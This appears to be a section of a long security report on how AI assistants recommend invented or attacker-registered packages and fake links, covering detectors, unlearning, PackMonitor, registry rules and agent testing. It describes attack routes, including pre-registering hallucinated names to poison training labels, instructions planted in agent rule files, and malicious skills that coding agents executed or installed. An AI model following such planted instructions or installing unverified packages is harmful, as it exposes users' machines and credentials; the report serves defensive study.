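A bad article mostly wastes the reader's time, and the reader can judge it before acting on it. A fake login page captures a password as soon as the user enters it, and an install command may run an attacker's code immediately. A login link also offers little benefit over what the user would have done otherwise. A bank's customer, for example, can usually open the bank's app or copy the address from a statement.

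In Netcraft's 2026 test of questions about banks and shops, 0.28 percent of the links were malicious. If an assistant's links were generally that risky, it could safely suggest articles, but the risk would be more than five times the acceptable level for a bank's login page.

The cost also depends on where the user or agent acts. Installing a package on a disposable machine with no passwords might risk $50 instead of $50,000, which raises the acceptable chance of harm from 0.04 to 40 percent. But recommending an article that tells readers to run a command requires as much evidence as recommending the command itself.

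A limit that looks strict for one user can still allow a lot of harm across many users. With a limit of 0.04 percent, a million install suggestions could lead to 400 compromised computers. An assistant shouldn't stop checking just because a recommendation meets the limit. Another check is worthwhile whenever the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes, and an automatic lookup takes very little of either.

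### What an existence check removes

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 package suggestions, 40 of them invented, and attackers have registered 1 percent of the invented ones:

| Suggestions | Before the existence check | After the existence check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real packages | 960 | 960 |
| Invented and unregistered | 39.6 | 0 |
| Invented and registered by an attacker | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The check removes 99 percent of the invented packages but none of the harmful ones, which average four in every 10,000 suggestions. A suggestion that passes the check has about a 0.042 percent chance of doing harm. At $50,000 per compromise, the expected loss is about $21 per suggestion, slightly more than the $20 benefit.

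The example depends on several assumptions:

- The 4 percent rate of invention lies within the range of 3.6 to 5.0 percent that Churilov measured for models answering without search.
- The 1 percent comes from the 25 of 2,282 invented names that somebody registered within about six months. Those are distinct names, so if attackers choose the names that models repeat most, more than 1 percent of the invented suggestions will be dangerous.
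- Every registrant is an attacker. Churilov confirmed malware under only one name. If that was the only malicious one, the 0.4 falls to about 0.018 and the expected loss to about 91 cents.
- The 960 real packages are all safe and suit the request, which is too optimistic.
- The lookup always works.

The 0.4 also excludes names that attackers had registered before the models answered, because Churilov counted those as real packages. It therefore covers about six months of new registrations and could grow while people keep using the same model.

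The existence check is still worth making because it saves the user a failed installation and can stop an assistant from writing a nonexistent name into documentation or a skill file, where the name would remain if an attacker registered it later. But the result may be out of date within hours, so an assistant should repeat the check just before an installation.

If the assistant looks up a package name and doesn't find it, it should go back to the project's documentation or look for a solution that needs no new package. If it keeps guessing until it finds a name that exists, it may end up with an unrelated package or an attacker's.

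Using the registry to train a model carries a similar risk. Churilov describes a training method that suppresses invented names by using registry lookups to decide which names are valid. An attacker who registers an invented name beforehand can get it labeled as valid.

### Evidence about who controls a name

To answer the other two questions, an assistant needs evidence that an attacker can't easily produce. The following ranking is a judgment about how hard each kind is to fake, since nobody seems to have measured how much each one reduces harm:

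| Evidence, strongest first | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| Official documentation on a site already known to belong to the owner | The documentation may contain a mistake, or an attacker may have broken into the site |
| A link from another site or account that the owner is known to control | The link may be old, and somebody else may now own its destination |
| A publisher with a long record of maintaining widely used packages | An attacker may have stolen the account or taken over the project |
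| An old package or domain | An attacker can register a name and wait, or buy an expired domain |
| Agreement between several sources | One person may have written them all, or they may have copied the same mistake |

The main difficulty with official documentation is confirming that it is official. A label on the page saying "official site" doesn't prove it, so an assistant that found the page by searching needs to learn the correct domain from another source, such as a financial regulator's register of banks. Even genuine documentation can name the wrong package, as Eriksen found with a database library, so the assistant still needs to look up the package's name.

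If a software maker's known website links to a package, the maker has probably endorsed it, but a link from the package's page to the maker is almost no evidence of that, because the package's publisher can link to anyone.

Agreement between sources ranks last because it is hard to tell whether they are independent. Independent sources that had each used the software would be much better evidence. Chen, Ren and colleagues misled some models with fabricated pages that only appeared to be independent. Asking a second model isn't an independent check either, because the models that Churilov tested often invented the same names.

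A match in a malware database is a strong reason not to recommend a package, even if the registry has since removed the malware. New malware won't be listed yet, so the lack of a match doesn't show that a package is safe.

Several warning signs can come from a single fact. A package published last week will naturally have few releases, few links and a publisher with little history. An assistant that treats these as separate evidence will overestimate the danger of honest new projects.

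### A detector that gives probabilities

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, June 2026) describes a detector that tries to combine whether a package exists with some of this other evidence. It reads the import statements in Python code, ignores the standard library, and looks up the remaining names on PyPI. It has a list of 15 common modules whose packages have different names, so it doesn't mistake those modules for invented packages.

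If a package exists, the detector checks whether it first appeared within the previous 180 days, and then looks at its releases, author and summary. Each finding has a starting probability that the name is invented, including names that an attacker has since registered:

| Finding | Starting values | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name is missing from PyPI | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
| It is missing and one character away from a real name | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
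| The lookup failed | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| The package is new and has one release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| The package is new and names no real author | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| The package is new and has an empty or one-word summary | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

The two numbers in a Beta distribution work like counts of earlier cases. Beta(3, 7) corresponds to a finding that has been right three times and wrong seven times, which gives a probability of 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30. If a person inspects a package and judges the alarm false, the second number increases by one and the probability falls to 3 ÷ 11, or 0.27. After 20 false alarms and no correct ones, it would be 3 ÷ 30, or 0.10. Hillah and colleagues give 0.13, apparently an arithmetic error. The probability for the rule for missing names changes more slowly because its starting values are larger. Twenty contrary cases would lower it only from 0.98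 to 0.82.

When several findings apply, the detector uses the highest probability. Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong because the findings are related, and a new package is likely to trigger more than one. Hillah and colleagues suggest that a company could send anything above 0.20 to a person for review and block anything above 0.90. These thresholds would block a missing package automatically and send a suspicious new one for review.

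Hillah and colleagues derive the first three starting probabilities from how registry lookups work, and describe the three for new packages as engineering judgment. They did not base any of the starting probabilities on a measurement of how often the finding is right.

A test of the detector covered 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. In 1,134 answers to ordinary programming tasks, mostly involving well-known libraries, the models invented no packages. All the invented packages came from the other 600 answers, where the prompts asked for obscure or made-up libraries. The assumption of 40 invented packages per 1,000 suggestions is therefore probably too high for routine work with familiar libraries.

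The detector's probabilities look well calibrated at first. Hillah and colleagues grouped its alarms by probability and compared each group's stated probability with the share of its alarms that were correct. The average gap was 1.6 percentage points with the registry rules alone and 2.9 points with the rules for new packages added.

However, the researchers decided whether a name was invented by looking it up on PyPI, and the detector also checks PyPI to decide whether a name is missing. The small gap therefore mostly shows that one lookup agrees with another. The two should agree perfectly under the researchers' definitions, but the results imply about 10 false alarms and 29 invented names that the detector missed. The researchers don't adequately explain these errors.

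The rules for new packages produced ten more alarms, each with a stated probability of 30 percent. The researchers counted all ten as false because both of the packages involved existed, so the detector's measured success rate in this group was zero. The gap between 30 percent and zero barely affects the overall average because there were 225 other alarms.

Hillah and colleagues reply that a PyPI lookup can't recognize a package that an attacker has registered, so the zero doesn't show that 0.30 is wrong. That is true, but for the same reason the test can't confirm 0.30. They did not determine whether either package was malicious, and stress that both may be legitimate young projects. Even if they had, two packages would be too few to estimate the rate. If 30 percent of such packages were malicious, a sample of two would still have a 49 percent chance of containing none. Estimating the rate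 to within about 10 percentage points would require inspecting roughly 80 packages.

The detector is therefore calibrated for predicting whether a package exists, which the registry lookup has already established. Its calibration is unknown for registered packages, which are the ones that can run harmful code. The decision rule also can't use the detector's probabilities directly. A missing package gets 0.98 because its name is almost certainly invented, but nobody can install it yet, whereas a registered package with a probability of 0.30 could run harmful code today.

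The rules for new packages are still a sensible way to choose what to review. A new package with no named author needs more evidence whether its real chance of being harmful is 30 percent or 0.3 percent, because both are above the limit of 0.04 percent. But an attacker controls the author's name, the summary and the number of releases, so a package that triggers none of these rules may still be dangerous.

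### Whether people check for themselves

Many users won't check a recommendation if the assistant leaves the checking to them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some always checked the chatbot's answers, while others never did.

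Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. This casts doubt on any plan that relies on people noticing which recommendations look risky. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

The questions were trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, and participants received £0.10 for each one they answered. They might have been more careful if a mistake could have affected their own bank account. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, far more often than current models invent packages, and people who rarely see a mistake have even less reason to keep checking.

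People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. A second assistant may help less with package names and links, because it may make the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments in which searching for information about false news articles made people more likely to believe them.

Programmers aren't necessarily safer. Hillah and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 participants in which programmers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, but thought it was more secure. These experiments suggest that an assistant shouldn't count on the user to catch a poisoned recommendation. They don't measure how often a user would, because none of them tested whether people check a package's publisher or a login page's domain.

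### Choosing a response

An assistant that isn't sure about an identifier has several options besides giving it or refusing to help:

| Response | When it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Recommend it without a warning | The evidence is strong, or a mistake would cost little |
| Recommend it with a warning | The remaining risk is acceptable, and the user can do something about it |
| Point to the official route | A mistake would be costly, and the user has a safer way to get there |
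| Ask a question | Several real candidates fit, and the user can tell them apart |
| Decline to name one | The identifier doesn't exist, or nothing shows who controls it |

When a user wants a bank's login page, it is usually best for the assistant to suggest the bank's app, a saved bookmark or the address on a statement. The user loses almost nothing by not getting a link. For software, the assistant can send the user to the maker's installation page if it knows which site belongs to the maker.

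Asking the user a question helps only if they know the answer, and they usually don't know which account owns a GitHub project. It would be better for the assistant to find the project through its known website, or to show the user the candidates with the evidence for each.

An assistant that declines to name a package may still be able to write the code with the standard library or another package it has already checked. If not, it can say that it found no trustworthy package for the job.

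A warning lets the assistant still give the answer, but people would soon learn to ignore warnings if they appeared on every package. In the worked example, warning about every package that passed the existence check would produce about 2,400 warnings for each harmful package. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults.

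A useful warning is specific and rare. If the assistant writes that a package first appeared three weeks ago and lists no author, the user has a reason to look further. A general reminder to verify packages before installing them gives the user nothing to act on. If the chance of harm is above the acceptable limit, the assistant shouldn't recommend a command even with a warning, because some users will copy it anyway.

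### What AI companies ask of their models

The companies' published rules are clearest about instructions from strangers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives no authority to tool outputs or quoted text, so a model should ignore instructions in a web page unless someone with authority, such as the user, has told it to follow them. This exception matters for software because a user who asks an agent to follow a repository's installation guide has arguably given that guide some authority.

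This rule doesn't help a model judge factual claims, such as a fake shop's claim to be official. For factual mistakes, the 2025 document suggests limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the new version's five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An assistant falls short of honesty in this sense when it presents an unchecked package name as a ready-made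 command.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new version of the spec treats manipulation by third parties as a separate risk category. Under it, models should also seek clarification when needed or offer safer alternatives. But OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but cites AI-generated analysis that found no practical difference, because users could already authorize side effects.

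Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions arguably apply to install commands and login pages. Requiring an assistant to establish who controls the identifier in those cases would fit Anthropic's approach. The assistant could still use its judgment when suggesting things to read and in other cases where a mistake would do little harm.

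These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

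## Preventing bad recommendations in models, tools and registries

A defence can work during the model's training, while the model writes its answer, before the assistant shows the answer or acts on it, at the registry, or on the computer that installs the package. Researchers have tested the early defences mostly on invented package names, so the results are weak evidence of how well those defences work against fake shops or pasted commands.

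### Training the model to invent fewer names

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. In their 2024 study, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues fine-tuned two open coding models on answers that contained no invented packages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, set out the benefit and the cost:

| Model | Invented packages, before and after | Exercises solved, before and after |
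| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% → 2.66% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% → 10.27% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

The exercises come from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder's score on them fell by more than a third and CodeLlama's by about three-quarters. The fine-tuned models also often ignored formatting instructions. Few people would accept a coding assistant that had become this much worse at coding, even if it invented very few package names.

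Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove the invented names without the damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, works in a loop:

1. The model writes code for a set of tasks and lists the packages for each one.
2. A program looks up every package name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and labels it valid or invented.
3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and holds the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
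4. Training repeats on the same answers several times before the model writes new ones.
5. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the task and the loop continues.

Training tries to minimize a weighted sum of three penalties:

total = 1.00 × penalty for valid names + 1.25 × penalty for invented names + 1.00 × penalty for other text

For valid names and other text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the model's probability for each token. It falls as the token becomes more likely. For an invented name, the penalty is −log σ(−β log(p_new ÷ p_old)), where p_old is the original model's probability for the name, p_new is the current model's, β sets the strength, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This penalty levels off near zero once the name has become much rarer than it was, so training stops lowering the name's probability before doing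 so damages the model.

On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, the share of invented packages fell from 21.23 to 2.56 percent, while the average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6 percent. On a 16-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 27.75 to 6.13 percent, but the coding average dropped from 77.4 to 73.2 percent. This is a far better trade-off between reducing invented packages and preserving coding ability than ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

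The test was narrow, though, because Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 tasks chosen because the model invented package names for them, then tested on 40 rewordings of those tasks. The result shows that the model hadn't just memorized the wording, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a new task. The side effects also spread further than the paper's summary suggests. By a standard measure of how far a model's word probabilities have moved, the smaller model changed by 1.42 on package questions, 0.99 on ordinary instructions and only 0.08 on code.

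Model editing, which trains a small add-on for selected parts of the model, worked less well on new tasks. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* describes an add-on of about 731 kilobytes that cut the rate of invented packages by 65.4 percent on new requests for package recommendations. The reduction was 34.0 percent when the same edited models recommended install commands and only 12.8 percent when they wrote code. Adaptive unlearning may have the same weakness, because its test mostly counted names that the model gave when asked directly for packages.

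A more serious weakness is that an attacker can register an invented name before the company saves its copy of the registry. The lookup then labels the name valid, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues point out that nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake. Churilov relates this to his finding that roughly 11 in 1,000 invented names gained an owner within six months. Those names would by then be wrongly labeled valid, although most of their owners may be harmless.

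Checking names against an older copy of the registry would classify those 11 correctly, but it would also classify every real package published since then as invented. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the copy for malicious registrations. On npm, an audit would also have to find the placeholders that replace removed malware, because they appear as existing packages in a simple lookup.

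### Restricting names while the model writes

PackMonitor blocks package names that aren't on its list as the model writes them, without changing the model's training. Suppose the list contains only numpy, numba and pandas, and the model has written "pip install num". The model gives "py" a probability of 30 percent, "ba" 10 percent, and all other continuations 60 percent in total. PackMonitor sets the 60 percent to zero because none of those continuations leads to a listed name, and rescales the other two to 75 and 25 percent. The model can't stop at "num" either, because "num" isn't on the list.

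A second component detects install commands inside blocks of code, so that the restriction doesn't affect ordinary text. The real list held 706,618 PyPI names. Converting a list of that size into a form the program can follow character by character takes about 4.4 seconds, but the program does this once and then reloads the result in less than a tenth of a second.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts that another model wrote to provoke invented packages. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.25 and 8.39 percent to zero. Answers took 7 to 28 percent longer. The researchers put the added delay at 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but their timings show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama.

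The zero follows from the design, provided that the list is right. It covers less than it seems to:

- The guarantee applies to names after "pip install" in a block of code. It doesn't cover import statements, files that list a project's requirements, or an agent's work from start to finish.
- A slopsquatted package is on the public list, so PackMonitor allows it.
- A package published after the last update of the list is unavailable, even if it is the right one.
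- A listed package may have nothing to do with the task.

The last point matters most, because PackMonitor doesn't add to the model's knowledge. In the example above, the model most likely would have written a name that wasn't on the list, and PackMonitor made it write numpy or numba instead. An ordinary existence check would have reported an error, and the assistant could then have looked for the right package. PackMonitor replaces that error with a real package that may be the wrong one.

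Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the substituted packages suited the task. They report that HumanEval scores didn't change, but PackMonitor acts only on install commands, which HumanEval exercises rarely require. They also conclude that the number of recommended packages hardly changes, but the number for CodeLlama rose from 1,004 to 1,514.

A company could get much more from PackMonitor by giving it the company's own list of approved packages, which the design allows. PackMonitor would then block any install command from naming an unapproved package. It would also help to treat a blocked name as a sign that the model was guessing, and to search for the package before continuing. PackMonitor needs the model's probabilities for every token, so it suits people who run a model themselves and companies that provide one, but customers of a chat assistant can't add it.

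### Correcting names at answer time

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model's parameters unchanged. They tested eight small open models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, using 1,000 package requests per language, and ran each test three times. GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests from descriptions of popular packages.

One defence puts five relevant entries from the registry into the prompt. Another, Self-Refine, has the model criticize and revise its own answer up to five times. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and Nudging lets another model from the same family choose the token when the main model is unsure. The remaining three compare the model's predictions with those of a weaker model or of its own earlier layers. These are the average shares of invented packages across the eight models:

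| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Registry entries in the prompt | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Self-Refine | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive Decoding | 24.4% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 29.8% |
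| Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding | 27.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Registry entries helped most in three languages but made results for JavaScript much worse, raising the rate for seven of the eight models. Djire and colleagues suspect that the index of npm packages or the way they searched it caused the problem. If so, a better index might fix it. A developer who tested only Python would have missed the problem. The benefit also varies between studies. When Liu and colleagues put registry information into prompts, the rate for DeepSeek-Coder fell only from 8.39 to 5.77 percent, and the rate for a Qwen model rose slightly.

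Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Self-Refine cut Llama 8B's rate in Python from 24.5 to 10.8 percent, but more than doubled the larger DeepSeek model's rate, from 12.6 to 26.4 percent. DoLa gave the smaller DeepSeek model rates above 83 percent in every language, but slightly improved Mistral 7B.

Some of the improvement comes from recommending fewer packages. Across all the models, the number of Python packages recommended fell from 79,965 without a defence to 17,628 with Nudging. The researchers counted a recommended package as useful if it was among the real ones whose descriptions best matched the task. By this measure greedy decoding offered the best balance, and it needs no extra computation. Self-Refine's gains on lists of packages didn't carry over to complete programs, where it increased the number of invented packages along with the number of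 real ones.

The researchers then prompted the models to install packages that didn't exist. Without a defence, 73.2 percent of the packages in the answers were invented. Registry entries lowered this to 59.3 percent and Self-Refine to 59.9 percent. One of these two defences gave the best result in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. A defence that works on an ordinary question may give little protection to a user who has copied a wrong name from old documentation.

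All these models are far weaker than the ones behind current assistants, which invent fewer names. The percentages won't apply to current assistants, and the ranking may not either.

Another approach is to check a finished answer and ask again if it contains a suspicious name. *Names Can Hurt* describes an assistant that looks for packages in blocks of code, judges each one partly by its registry record, and retries at rising temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. If every attempt fails, it passes the task to another model. A higher temperature makes a different answer more likely, but that answer may contain a new invented name, as Unit 42's results for web addresses suggest. Giving the model the correct registry information before it retries would probably work better.

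### Controls in the assistant's tools

**Searching before fetching.** When Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI, the agent skipped the search in about a third of runs, and 36.2 percent of all its usable addresses were wrong. The rate would have been 6.6 percent if the agent had always searched and searching had always worked as well as it did in the runs that included it.

The model shouldn't decide whether to search, because small changes in the wording of a request affect the decision. Spira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when users told it to clone a project, but searched 80 percent of the time when they asked it to print the clone command. Gemini 3 Flash did nearly the reverse. No wording was safe with every model. The researchers therefore suggest making the fetching tool refuse to download anything until a search has taken place.

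Results from Gemini CLI suggest that searching helps. It searched in only 74 of 500 runs, but none of those 74 ended with an address that an attacker could have claimed. Seven ended at the wrong existing project and 14 gave no address, so searching adds a step and occasionally fails. It can also fail when two projects share a name. For one such project, all three models were wrong about half the time, even with the wording that worked best elsewhere.

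Where the tool searches also matters. When an assistant searched the skill marketplace ClawHub, it installed the top result without showing the user the alternatives. For three skills documented in Chinese, an English search didn't return the genuine skill in the first ten results. A marketplace could prevent much of this by showing each skill's exact identifier next to its title and letting users copy it.

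**Link screening.** An assistant can check a web address before displaying it, and again when the user clicks, because the page may have changed in between. Each available check has a gap:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the domain exists | Invented domains that nobody holds | Every domain an attacker has registered |
| Whether a blocklist includes it | Known scams, including those a model has memorized | New domains, which have no history |
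| When somebody registered it | Many new phishing sites | Domains that an attacker has aged or bought after they expired |
| Whether it is on a list of the brand's own domains | Fake login pages and shops for brands on the list | Small brands that nobody has listed |

The list of official domains is the strongest check, because an attacker can't get onto it by registering a domain. It also takes the most work to maintain, so it makes sense to start with banks, payment services and large shops, where a wrong link does the most harm. When no official domain is on record, the assistant can leave out the link.

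Screening by domain doesn't help when the harmful content is on a trusted site, for example in a shared conversation on an assistant's own domain. The tool would have to check the page itself and where its links lead. Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7 percent of answers, even after whatever screening the four assistants already did.

**Approval before installation.** An agent can ask for approval before it installs anything. Asking only for approval is nearly useless because most people will agree, as Eriksen admitted he would have. The agent should also show who publishes the package, when it first appeared, and whether its name came from the model's memory, a web page or a skill file.

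Agents should also ask rarely enough that people read the question. One workable rule is to ask only about packages the project doesn't already use. In the 2025 study of library use, only 1.3 percent of agent-written changes added a new package, so this rule might interrupt a developer about once every 75 changes, or more often if the agent tries packages that it later drops.

A tool has to check the package itself, wherever the suggestion came from, because it can't rely on detecting the instruction that led to it. According to *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), instructions planted in the files that guide coding agents can make them adopt an attacker's package, and existing detectors either miss most of these files or raise many false alarms.

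**Isolated execution.** An agent can run unfamiliar code on a disposable machine with no passwords and little network access. This limits the damage from a bad recommendation but doesn't make one less likely. NanoClaw, an assistant that Spira and colleagues tested, runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer. It still carried out the malicious skill's instructions in all ten trials. The researchers recorded whether the code ran but not what it could have reached from inside the container, so the result doesn't show that the container failed.

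Isolation has to cover every route to the network, including other programs on the same computer. ZeroClaw blocked the usual command for sending data out, but the agent sent the conversation through the user's browser instead.

Reading a skill's scripts before running them helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 was the only model that did this fully, and the hidden program ran in four of its ten trials. With the Claude models, the program ran in every trial in which they installed the skill.

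Isolation also ends when somebody moves the finished project to another machine. If the project's list of requirements still includes the malicious package, installing them on the new machine downloads the package again.

### Rules at the registry

A registry can protect all its users, including those whose assistants check nothing. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some variant spellings as the same name. Churilov's disclosure in April 2026 gives a rare measure of how much such rules achieve, because he asked PyPI's security team and Socket which of the names invented by all five models an outsider could register.

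| Registry | Names disclosed | Open to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI | 109 as first reported, 121 in the stored data | 41 |
| npm | 18 | 12 |

PyPI's rules therefore blocked about two-thirds of the PyPI names. On npm, Socket excluded six: four in a scope that belongs to the makers of the Ember framework, one that was already published, and one placeholder for removed malware. Overall, an outsider could have registered 53 names, or roughly 40 percent of the list.

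That share may not hold for invented names in general. Names that all five models produce tend to be close to real ones, so PyPI's rules may cover them unusually well. Churilov later removed 26 Python names because they were correct module names. PyPI hadn't told him which 41 names were open, so he couldn't recalculate the share.

A registry could go further and block every name that resembles that of an existing package. This would make it harder for honest developers to name their packages, since almost any short name resembles an existing one.

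Blocking only the invented names that models have in common would be more precise. npm's scopes already protect four of the 104 names in the corrected list. The other 100, some of which PyPI already prohibits, account for 40 percent of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data (2,551 of 6,363). A registry would have to identify the shared names again for new models, but this would take little work. The remaining mentions are spread over more than 2,000 names, and blocking them all would leave future projects with fewer plausible names.

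Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms register likely mistaken names themselves and redirect people to the genuine project. This works when the right destination is obvious, as with a command whose package has a slightly different name, but not when the name refers to nothing in particular. They also suggest that GitHub forbid two accounts from using the same repository name, but this would stop developers from copying a project to their own account under its original name, which they routinely do.

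npm's placeholders for removed malware protect a name only after somebody has found the malware. They also miss names whose owners withdrew their packages themselves. Churilov found 15 of these among the npm names that models suggested, and two of them had a record of malware.

A placeholder also causes a small problem for assistants, because it passes an existence check. An assistant that looks up a package should recognize npm's placeholder and tell the user that the registry removed malware published under that name.

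### Controls on the installing computer

**Pinned versions.** A project can record the exact version of each package it uses, along with a digital fingerprint of the file. Later installations fetch the same file or fail. This protects the project against a clean package that becomes harmful in a later update. It doesn't protect the first installation, and if the project recorded the wrong package, later installations will keep fetching it. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody updates the record.

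**Private mirrors.** A company can keep its own collection of approved packages and set its computers to install from nowhere else. If an AI assistant recommends a package name it invented, the install then fails even if an attacker has registered the name, because nobody has approved it. For packages, this is the strongest defence an installer has, but staff must spend time reviewing each new request.

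A mirror's protection depends on how it handles a package it doesn't have. Some mirrors fetch whatever a user requests from the public registry and keep a copy, which saves bandwidth but involves no approval step. The company must also stop its package managers from checking the public registry directly, or dependency confusion remains possible.

Some package managers can enforce a **minimum package age** by refusing to install anything published within the last few days. The delay gives scanners and other users time to find malware, and it has few drawbacks apart from slower security fixes.

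A minimum package age works less well against slopsquatting than against a hijacked update to a popular package. Half of the registered names in Churilov's unpublished group appeared at least 89 days into a period of about 190 days, so a typical one had existed for roughly 100 days by the end. A seven-day minimum would have blocked it for only the first seven. The rule helps a great deal if somebody finds the malware within a week, but a package that few people install may go unnoticed for much longer. The look-alike packages on PyPI in 2017, for example, lasted three months.

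The setting should also measure age from the right date. Checking the age of each version catches a sudden malicious update, while checking the age of the whole package catches a newly claimed name. An attacker who registers a name early and waits gets past both checks.

### Which routes the defences cover

Combining defences helps only if they fail in different ways. Unlearning, PackMonitor and an existence check can all accept the same malicious package once it is registered, because each can use the public registry to decide which names are valid. A private mirror adds more protection because it relies on someone approving packages instead.

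Few of these defences help a person who pastes a command from a shared conversation into a terminal. Stopping that attack falls mainly to the assistant company, the advertising company and the maker of the operating system.

In the table, "packages only" means that the defence does nothing about links or other commands.

| Defence | Registered invented name | Malicious page found by search | Hidden instructions | Shared conversation |
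| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or editing | Makes it rarer | No | No | No |
| PackMonitor with a public list | No, once the name is registered | No | No | No |
| Registry entries in the prompt | Makes it rarer | No | No | No |
| Search before fetching | Makes it rarer | No | No | No |
| Link screening | Some domains | Some domains | Some links | Only links to other sites |
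| Informed approval | Packages only | Packages only | Packages only | No |
| Isolated execution | Limits damage from code | Limits damage from code | Limits damage from code | Only if the user runs the command there |
| Registry name rules | Blocks some names | No | No | No |
| Pinned versions | Later changes only | Later changes only | Later changes only | No |
| Private mirror of approved packages | Packages only | Packages only | Packages only | Packages only |
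| Minimum package age | New packages only | New packages only | New packages only | New packages only |

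## Testing an assistant's recommendations from end to end

Defences that work separately can fail in combination, so an evaluator has to test the finished product with its search, memory and tools switched on. A score for the model alone can be a very poor guide to the product's safety. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave coding agents projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrusted source of packages. They tested models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and inside GitHub's Copilot CLI, and neither product was safer in general. When the source was a server on the same computer, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs inside Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 inside Copilot CLI. When the source was an outside website, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all 10 runs inside Copilot CLI and in none inside Claude Code.

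### Deciding what counts as a failure

The evaluator should write down what counts as a failure before seeing any answers. These outcomes need separate counts:

| Outcome | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| The answer leaves out the unsafe item | Safe, though it may not be useful |
| The answer names the item and advises against it | Safe |
| The answer names the item without comment | Unsafe mention |
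| The answer recommends the item with a warning | Unsafe recommendation |
| The answer recommends the item without a warning | Unsafe recommendation, and more serious |
| The agent installs, runs or submits data to the item | Unsafe action, whatever the agent writes afterward |

The last row matters because agents often notice a problem too late. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests of misleading package names, agents installed the wrong package in 91 runs and flagged the mistake afterward in 68 of them. The researchers rightly counted all 91 as failures, since a malicious package could already have run its code.

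Searching the answers for the unsafe name is quick, but it can't distinguish a recommendation from a warning. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, counted an answer as a failure if it contained the name of a fake brand. They checked the 1,154 failures in their main experiment and found that 99 percent put the brand in the list of recommendations, so the search worked well there. But when they told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands, the failure rate rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 24 points for the commercial models. They concluded that the caution had backfired, but some of the cautious models may have named the brand to warn against it.

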